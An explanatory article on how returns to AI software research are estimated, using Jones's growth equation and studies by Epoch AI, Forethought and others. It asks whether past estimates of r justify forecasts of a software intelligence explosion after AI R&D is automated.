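# Extrapolating returns to AI software research beyond the observed range of research inputs

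## What returns to research effort mean, and how far they are being extrapolated

Returns to research effort, written r, measure how much a technology improves as people put more research into it. Forecasters use r to judge whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could become self-accelerating, with AI systems taking over AI research and each improvement speeding up the next. In the standard model, this progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Researchers have estimated r mainly from the years 2012 to 2024, when humans did the research and their numbers grew at moderate rates. Forecasters now apply those estimates to increases in research effort of a thousandfold or more, and specialists disagree about whether the estimates hold at that scale.

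### What counts as software progress

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by improving the software that runs on it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts everything except the hardware as software. This includes the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, the prompting and fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" (the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps).

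Progress in training efficiency is fairly easy to measure. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, Forethought cites an estimate of one doubling about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. New abilities are harder to measure, and they are hard to separate from efficiency gains, because a developer who learns to train models more efficiently can make an equally good model more cheaply or a better one for the same money. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a better model.

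Software efficiency, A in the equations below, has to put both kinds of gain on one scale. It is how much AI performance, or AI labour, a fixed amount of computing power yields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This rule is convenient but strained because, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak early model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

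### Jones's equation

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. For software it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research input, the effective amount of research effort from humans or AI systems at a given time. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

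The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), measures how strongly the growth rate responds when more research effort goes in at the same time. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ = 1, the growth rate doubles. If λ = 0.6, it rises by only about 52%, because some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software improves. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "fishing-out effect".

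An earlier model by Paul Romer is the special case β = 0 and λ = 1, in which a research staff of constant size keeps productivity growing at a constant rate forever. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), however, reports that research input in the United States grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or roughly thirtyfold in all, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year. One would expect this pattern if ideas get harder to find, though Erdil and colleagues caution that the figures are only weak evidence that this measure of research input drives productivity at all.

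The formula for r follows from the case in which R and A both grow at constant rates. For A's growth rate to stay constant, the push from rising effort has to cancel the drag from rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. This gives:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

On a steady growth path, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. The same ratio for the American economy is about 0.27 doublings of productivity per doubling of research. Published central estimates for software are higher, between 0.8 and 4 in the list in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

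### What happens when AI does the research

Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate what happens if AI systems do all the research and the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If the requirement then keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

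Jones's equation gives the general version. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this for R gives:

growth rate of A = θ × (kA)^λ × A^(−β) = θk^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses "foom" for the accelerating case and "fizzle" for the slowing one. The accelerating case is also called a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from software gains alone, with computing hardware held fixed.

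How sharply progress accelerates or fades depends on λ as well as r, because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden assume for duplication, the figures are:

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length after ten doublings compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 93% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
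| 0.8 | 0.75 | 111% | 283% |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain in efficiency. By then the loop with r = 1.2 runs twice as fast as at the start, and the loop with r = 0.8 runs nearly three times as slowly. At r = 1.2 the shrinking doublings also add up to a finite time, about fifteen times the length of the first, at which A is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen; the infinity marks a date before which some factor missing from the equation must take over. (Ord also uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, so thresholds from that paper need translating.)

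The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, that thinking is the only input that matters, and that R rises in step with A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show that the third assumption holds when A measures how efficiently a given AI runs. When the gains come as more capable systems, it holds only if the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to capability, which they call a potentially questionable assumption.

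Automation would still matter if r were below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* starts from the observation that automating AI research speeds up progress even without an explosion. In the calculator, computing power keeps growing, and the AI workforce grows with it.

### More effort at once and more effort in total

A thousand people working for a year put in as many person-years as one person working for a thousand years, but nobody would expect them to make equal progress. Forecasts that extrapolate r beyond the observed range (the levels and growth rates of research input in the data behind the estimate) make an assumption about each situation, and discussions often fail to separate the two assumptions.

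A sudden, large increase in research effort tests λ. If a laboratory's research input grows 900-fold overnight, its pace changes by a factor of 900^λ, which is 59 if λ = 0.6 and about 8 if λ = 0.3. β does not matter yet because the software is still the same. It is tested as effort accumulates, because the loop raises A to levels that no one has observed, where the difficulty of finding further improvements may rise faster than it used to. Even if both exponents stay the same, keeping the pace steady through a thousandfold gain in A takes about 320 times the research input if r is 1.2, and about 5,600 times if r is 0.8.

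Past data barely separate λ from β, because when research effort grows exponentially, total past effort grows at the same rate as current effort. Erdil and colleagues show that if input and output both grow exponentially, a regression recovers r but not λ or β separately. The American productivity data come close to this case, with a correlation of 0.974 between input and output. The 67 yearly observations are therefore equivalent to only about three for telling the exponents apart. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence about its value.

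The same overlap explains why authors can define r differently and still agree about the past. Davidson and Houlden define it as the number of times software doubles when *cumulative* research input doubles, counting 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year. On a steady path, this gives the same r as the ratio of growth rates. After a sudden surge, the two can differ because the cumulative total depends on how long the surge has lasted. That total still builds up quickly. At 900 times the old effort, about four days of research adds as much input as the old team did in ten years.

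Even when r is known exactly, the timing of faster progress depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill, who produced those estimates, describe a λ above 1 as unrealistic because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. They attribute the problem partly to having too little data to estimate either exponent precisely. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is lowered to 0.6, the same calculation gives about three years.

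### The size of the gap

Staff at the leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, based on the OpenAI headcounts that Ho and Whitfill use. Tadepalli adopts almost the same rate after comparing it with a second estimate. At that rate, staff grows about twelvefold in three years. This is already much faster than in the economy Jones had in mind, where the number of researchers rises by a few per cent a year.

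The forecasts start from research inputs well beyond the observed range. In the scenario Davidson and Houlden use, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. That rise would take about eight years at the laboratories' recent hiring rate, but in the scenario it happens all at once, and the feedback loop starts from the higher level.

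A 900-fold rise in labour could raise the pace of progress by far less than 900-fold. One researcher who thinks 30 times faster does not duplicate a colleague's work, so Davidson and Houlden apply λ only to the 30 copies. After a further discount for fixed computing power, their simple model gives a 15-fold speed-up of software progress. After weighing other evidence, they settle on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Some of that evidence comes from *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress?*, which reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about the 900-fold scenario. Davidson and Houlden report that the answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. These are guesses about a situation none of the five has seen, but they come from people who do the work, and they imply that most of the extra labour would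 be wasted.

Other scenarios go higher. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Multiplying their number by their speed gives 10 million researcher-equivalents, and the piece gives a best guess of around 20-fold for the resulting speed-up.

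Chan and colleagues estimate the effective size of an AI research workforce from available computing power. OpenAI has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effective workforce of 20 million researchers. Allowing a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ now.

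That estimate is generous in some respects. It assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for research rather than for serving customers, and that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought also arrives at millions of researcher-equivalents, but allows that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved. But even the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range is hundreds of times the present staff, and they warn that the growth models behind these forecasts may not generalise to that much labour. Jones's equation, for example, taken literally, implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

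There are four main views on what happens beyond the observed range. Forethought treats past returns as a fair guide and concludes that r is probably high enough to set off an explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns shrink as software approaches its effective limit, the highest efficiency attainable in practice on given hardware, and are zero at that limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the tools available at any given moment limit how much research effort can be productive. The fourth view is that progress depends on experiments that need a great deal of computing power, so a fixed supply of computing power limits the gain from extra thinking, however much there is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this objection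 among the strongest.

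## What the 2012–2024 data say about returns in AI research

Researchers estimate r for a field of AI by comparing how fast its software efficiency grew with how fast its research input grew. Most central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1 and 2. Nearly all the intervals around them include values below 1, so the data do not show whether a feedback loop would accelerate or slow down.

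### How researchers estimate r

Researchers usually measure software efficiency by tracking how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Erdil and colleagues used an earlier finding that this amount halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, they instead used an estimate of sample efficiency, which rises as a system needs less practice to reach a given score. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.

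The measure of research input was the number of people who wrote papers listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly work. A paper counted as vision research if OpenAlex labelled it with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the use of many-layered neural networks), and as reinforcement learning research if it had the label "reinforcement learning".

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of authors. At one doubling every 9 months, the efficiency of vision software doubled about 13.3 times in ten years. Erdil and colleagues report a ratio of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors doubled about 9.2 times, a roughly 600-fold rise. In reinforcement learning, the ratio is 1.66, since efficiency doubled about 4.4 times and the number of authors doubled about 2.6 times.

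This ratio can mislead if growth was uneven. In computer chess, which has much more detailed data, the ratio is nearly three times the value that Erdil and colleagues get from a full statistical fit. They could not run a full fit for vision or reinforcement learning because each field has only one average growth rate. Estimating the three unknown constants in Jones's equation (θ, λ and β) requires at least four dated measurements of software efficiency, or more if progress is noisy.

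Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide spread of possible values for each constant, called a prior, and gives more weight to the values that make the observed growth likely. To calculate that likelihood, they added random fluctuations to Jones's equation. Their priors for λ and β each have a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. Together these imply a 90% range for r from 0.027 to 37.5, or about three orders of magnitude. Taking account of the single growth rate for vision narrowed the range to 0.82–2.42.

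One number can narrow the range this much because the model already includes the growth in authors. Values of r far from the ratio of the two growth rates would make the observed progress unlikely, so the central estimates end up close to the simple ratios: 1.44 for vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. Erdil and colleagues chose the prior's time scale so that steady exponential growth in both series is the typical outcome, and they warn that this choice significantly affects the results. With one observation per field, nobody can test whether the equation fits the data.

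### The estimates

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill reapplied the same method to vision and reinforcement learning and extended it to language models. They say they measured research input by the number of papers, which gives more weight to productive researchers, but Chan and colleagues say Ho and Whitfill used the number of unique authors. The central estimates for the three fields range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

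| Study | Data | Central estimate of r | Interval | Does it contain 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Yes |
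| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | No |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff and pooled efficiency estimates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Yes |

The intervals for both 2024 estimates contain 1, but in each, more than three quarters of the probability is above 1. Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues did this work, called returns above 1 very plausible but did not regard the data as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. It gave more weight to its chess estimate, which is slightly below 1, because the chess data are better.

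The only interval that excludes 1 is the one for language models, and a second calculation by Ho and Whitfill points the other way. They treat research input as a combination of staff and computing power and use figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. The formula is:

r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff. The weight ε is the percentage rise in research input from a 1% rise in computing power. Ho and Whitfill set it equal to computing power's share of research spending, which is correct if markets are competitive. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff, include their equity, and include a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use 0.67.

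The growth rates are 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. These are continuous rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 3, 3.7 and 2.3 each year. The formula then gives an r of 0.96, or between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range used for ε. If staff were the only input, the same data would give 1.29. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether computing power counts as a research input. The 0.96 applies to staff and computing power growing together, and extra labour alone would achieve less.

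Tadepalli's estimate also uses laboratory staff, which grew at a rate of 0.86, but leaves out computing power for experiments. Dividing a pooled efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07. When Tadepalli draws both rates at random from their plausible ranges, 56% of the draws give a ratio above 1.

These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two vision estimates use the same OpenAlex labels, and the vision growth rate that Erdil and colleagues used is also one of the four that Tadepalli pools. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth comes partly from Ho and Whitfill.

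### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

When software efficiency and research input grow at constant rates g_A and g_R, Jones's equation implies λg_R = βg_A. The growth rates therefore determine the ratio λ/β but not the size of either exponent. Doubling both exponents leaves the ratio unchanged, and a different value of θ offsets any change in the overall pace.

In the vision data, a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.21 fits steady growth exactly as well as a λ of 1.2 with a β of 0.83. The 90% intervals that Erdil and colleagues report for vision likewise constrain r much more tightly than λ or β. The top of the interval for r is about three times the bottom, while the interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, a factor of about 20, and the interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05.

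If research input suddenly jumps a hundredfold, progress becomes about four times faster at the bottom of the interval for λ and a trillion times faster at the top, which is implausible. The central estimates of λ, 1.41 for vision and 1.48 for reinforcement learning, depend a good deal on the prior, which puts half its weight on values above 1. Tadepalli rules out values above 1 from the start.

To estimate the exponents separately, researchers would need data from a period in which research input moved sharply away from its trend. More years of smooth growth add little information, as the American productivity record shows.

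Even the ratio is reliable only if growth has reached a steady rate. Jones's equation implies that after hiring speeds up, software progress takes roughly 1/(β × g_A) years to approach its new steady rate. With Ho and Whitfill's efficiency growth rate of 1.1, that is about 11 months if β is 1 but more than three and a half years if β is 0.25. The laboratory figures start only in late 2022. If hiring sped up then and β is small, software progress had not yet approached its new steady rate, and the ratio understates r.

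### Measurement errors and their direction

As a measure of research input, author counts leave out people who train models but do not publish, and they miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Language models commonly use them, but the idea owes much to computer vision research. Counting only OpenAI's staff also misses outside ideas, because the company draws on academic research.

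The direction of the error depends on whether the number of people left out grew faster or more slowly than the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than the laboratories, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r. But they also note that ideas from outside the laboratories may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

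The labels can also exaggerate growth. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow counts in a new field often rise much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Deep learning was a small speciality in 2012, and many of the researchers later counted under that label may have moved from other kinds of vision research. If so, the 600-fold rise overstates the growth in relevant effort. If true research input grew by 50% a year instead of the roughly 90% in the author count, r for vision would be about 2.3 instead of 1.45.

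Counting heads also treats every researcher as equally productive. If newcomers to a fast-growing field contribute less than existing researchers, effective research input grew more slowly than the head count, and the estimate of r is again too low. Another problem is that researchers choose their fields. When people move into an area because it looks promising, part of the correlation between effort and progress arises because progress attracts effort. Erdil and colleagues, discussing their chess data, say this could bias the result in either direction.

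Testing whether λ could be zero would be a basic check on whether research input affects progress at all, but that test is impossible with one growth rate. The prior that Erdil and colleagues use also allows only positive values of λ. The AI estimates therefore assume that more research causes faster progress and measure only the size of that effect.

The vision estimates measure how much computing power it takes to train a system. A feedback loop on fixed hardware depends more directly on inference efficiency, which is how little computing power a trained system needs to do a given amount of work, because this determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run. The reinforcement learning estimates measure sample efficiency, which is also a poor match. Epoch AI therefore says that r = 1 is not always a meaningful dividing line for these estimates.

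Inference efficiency may be improving faster, which would make r higher than the training data suggest. Tadepalli's main source tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Inference efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year on this measure, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.7-fold, and the data cover only a small group of models between April 2024 and November 2025. The staff figures used to calculate r mostly begin in late 2022, so the growth rates for staff and efficiency describe different periods.

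Tadepalli pools this estimate with three based on training. Dividing each of the four by the same growth in staff shows how much depends on the choice:

| Measure of software efficiency | Growth rate a year | r with staff growth of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of vision models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

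The last row counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones. Excluding this row would raise the pooled estimate, but it would also mean assuming that gains tied to scale continue when computing power stops growing.

The published intervals for r may be too narrow because the efficiency data are uncertain. For vision, the estimated doubling time is 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, but Erdil and colleagues use only the 9-month figure in their calculation. With the same growth in the number of authors, a doubling time of 4 months would give an r of 3.3 and one of 25 months would give 0.52, a wider range than the interval they report.

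Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about the growth rate of efficiency matters most. In a model where an explosion also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, learning the true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

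An average growth rate can also hide changes over time. Ho and Whitfill assume that software improved at a constant rate but call the evidence for this quite weak. They suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Most estimates cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out gains from post-training, which refines the model afterwards, and from better scaffolding. Chan and colleagues expect that including these gains would raise r. They expect the same from fully counting gains in capability, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher. Ho and Whitfill are less sure about capability. Greater intelligence might be very valuable in research, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly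 than efficiency, so measuring output by intelligence could lower r.

Researchers' computing power grew greatly over the period, alongside their labour, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as with λ and β. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers' effort may have come from larger experiments, or from ideas that work only in large models. If so, r is too high as a guide to a feedback loop on fixed hardware. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

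These errors do not simply cancel out. The omitted gains and inflated author counts suggest that r could be well above the central estimates, but nobody has measured either effect. The error from omitting computing power can be roughly estimated. In Ho and Whitfill's laboratory data, including computing power as an input lowers r by about a quarter, from 1.29 to 0.96, which changes the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

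### What the estimates cover

The vision estimate covers ten years in which software efficiency rose about 10,000-fold and the number of authors rose roughly 600-fold. Erdil and colleagues' reinforcement-learning estimate covers only four years, in which efficiency rose 20-fold and the number of authors rose sixfold. The laboratory estimates cover only three years, in which staff grew about twelvefold. For language models, Tadepalli uses training data from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023.

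A 600-fold rise is close to the 900-fold increase in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, even if part of it reflects relabelling, but it happened more slowly. The number of vision authors grew about 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate a 900-fold rise would take nearly eleven years. In that time, new researchers can build on each other's results and laboratories can buy equipment for them. None of the datasets contains even a tenfold jump within a year, so they provide almost no evidence about how much a sudden surge would speed up research.

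The 2012–2024 data also contain no period in which research effort grew while computing power stayed fixed. Almost all the researchers were human, so the estimates do not show whether a thousand copies of one AI model would duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people with different training and interests would.

The data also can't show whether returns declined between the start and end of the period, because a single average growth rate is consistent with either a constant r or one that started high and fell below 1.

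## The case that past returns will hold

Some researchers think the historical value of r is a fair guide to at least the first period after AI takes over AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the fullest case for this in March 2025, writing for Forethought. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, drew on the same argument to estimate how soon progress would speed up.

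### Why the exponent might stay constant

Eth and Davidson start from the premise that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more work, and that each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. If a field's problems vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude, and researchers can work on them independently, each doubling of total work should make roughly the same number of new problems solvable. If that number is five and each solution makes software 20% more efficient, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of total work. That is an r of about 1.3, which holds for as long as the supply of harder problems lasts.

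The evidence from other technologies is indirect. In aerospace, shipbuilding and construction, unit costs have tended to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern has lasted for decades and across several orders of magnitude. Forethought acknowledges that these trends relate cost to production, and that people often attribute them to learning on the job instead of research. But research spending on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially, which makes these technologies a closer match for AI software.

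Values of r above 1 are also not unusual. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though both may be too high. But transistors and solar panels are well known partly because they kept improving, so they may not be typical.

Eth and Davidson consider a constant exponent much more plausible than the main alternatives. They also say this assumption is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would invalidate their whole analysis.

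### Why r could be higher than the estimates

They next argue that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. They estimate the doubling time for AI software at about six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubled every eight months, and the cost of running a language model of a given quality, which halved roughly every four months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank.

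As a check from outside AI, they looked at algorithms of every kind. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt". One reason for caution is that close to half of the classes barely improved, so the median falls between classes that made almost no progress and classes that made a great deal.

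The AI estimates also leave out two kinds of gain, and Forethought suggests that each could raise r by up to a factor of two. One is post-training and scaffolding, whose benefits multiply those of better training. A single such technique often improves performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training computation would. The other is new capabilities, which account for most of AI's growing economic importance. Including both gives a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power would no longer be growing. This range includes values on both sides of 1, and they call an explosion "at least decently likely".

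The appendix by Ho and Whitfill shows where capability enters the mathematics. Suppose the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A^c, where c measures how strongly better software expands the research workforce. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(cλ − β)

Progress then accelerates if c × r is above 1. If better software only lets the same hardware run more copies of the same AI, c is 1. If doubling training efficiency improves each AI enough to quadruple the effective workforce, c is 2, and an r of just over 0.5 is enough for acceleration.

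Chan and colleagues assume that c is 1. Davidson has suggested about 2, based on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. This evidence is weak, and the value of c can decide the outcome.

### How soon progress would become ten times faster

Chan and colleagues reach their estimate of about a year and a half, using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, in four steps:

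1. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software is improving training efficiency. The nine doublings add up to 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

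At that point, a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. This result holds only if r stays at its past level and nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress.

The weak point is λ, which should be below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress 2.6-fold.

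The table repeats the calculation for lower values of λ, adjusting β so that r stays at 1.39. Only the first row comes from Chan and colleagues.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain in software efficiency by the time the pace is tenfold | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | About 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | About 3,900-fold | 23 months |
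| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | About a million-fold | 37 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | About a trillion-fold | 72 months |

With the commonly assumed λ of 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 37 months, more than twice as long as in the original calculation, although r is the same. Raising c to 2 would more than make up the difference, reducing the time to about 10 months by the same method.

The starting pace also matters. Chan and colleagues start the loop at the present rate of progress, with no jump when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of humans. This assumption is cautious, but it makes it harder to see how implausible a λ of 1.40 is. With that value, a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately raise the pace about 16,000-fold.

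Forethought includes a jump and guesses that the first doubling after automation might take only a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, a further tenfold increase would take about four months with λ at 1.40 and about eight months with λ at 0.6.

A jump of that size would make progress fast for a while even if r were below 1. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month, r is 0.7 and there is no duplication. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

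### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a similar view using figures for language models. Greenblatt first put the probability that a software-only takeoff is feasible at roughly 50%, then raised it to about 60% after an exchange with Davidson. Greenblatt counted a takeoff only if it added the equivalent of more than 500 times the computing power expected from existing trends, or about five extra years of software progress.

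The calculation behind this started with software efficiency growing about 3.5-fold a year, computing power growing fourfold, and labour growing 1.6-fold after a discount for duplication. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This gives computing power a weight of 0.4 in research input and labour a weight of 0.6. After a reader corrected an error in the method, the result was:

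r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

On fixed hardware only labour grows, so the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, and progress slows. Greenblatt then accepted Davidson's argument that c is closer to 2 than to 1. This doubles the figure to 1.8, so progress accelerates, although the data on past progress are the same.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt gave a median forecast of four or five years of AI progress in the year after AI research is fully automated. Much of today's progress comes from growing computing power, so Greenblatt estimates that getting five years of overall progress from software alone would require about eight years' worth of software progress.

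Eight years of software progress in one year means an average pace eight times the present one, which doesn't require an accelerating feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up from automation is also eightfold, and if r were exactly 1, that pace would continue through the year. If r is 1.39 and λ is 0.6, an initial speed-up of about threefold would be enough. With no initial speed-up, Chan and colleagues' exponents give less than a year and a half of progress in the first year. Greenblatt's forecast therefore depends at least as much on the size of the initial speed-up as on whether r stays above 1.

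Patel objected that the easy discoveries would be gone by 2030, and that machine learning might then resemble the frontier of mathematics, where progress depends on deep, difficult ideas. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a much shallower field than mathematics, and that most of its progress comes from many modest improvements that usually add up without interfering with one another. His view is close to Eth and Davidson's premise that each idea improves software by some percentage.

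Patel also asked why researchers needed vast amounts of computing power before they got reasoning models to work, if extra thinking is so valuable. Greenblatt thinks plentiful computing power let them succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, which more and better labour could also have fixed. He may be right, but the history fits Patel's reading equally well, because laboratories gained staff and computing power at the same time.

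### How long returns would have to hold

Chan and colleagues and Forethought both accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI nears its limits. Their claim that past returns will hold covers only the first stretch after automation.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above the first systems that can do all AI research. Humans were the first species intelligent enough to do science, but that doesn't make them the most intelligent species possible. The first fully automated systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for greater efficiency. It follows that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes early, before researchers have used up the easier improvements.

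The first stretch has to be longer if λ is lower. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, r has to hold while software efficiency rises about 370-fold, well within the roughly 10,000-fold rise in the computer vision data. If λ is 0.6, r has to hold through a million-fold rise, 100 times the rise in those data. A lower λ therefore delays the tenfold pace and makes it more likely that returns will fall before progress reaches that pace.

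Chan and colleagues expect the research workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years of full automation, even if efficiency gains continue at their current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

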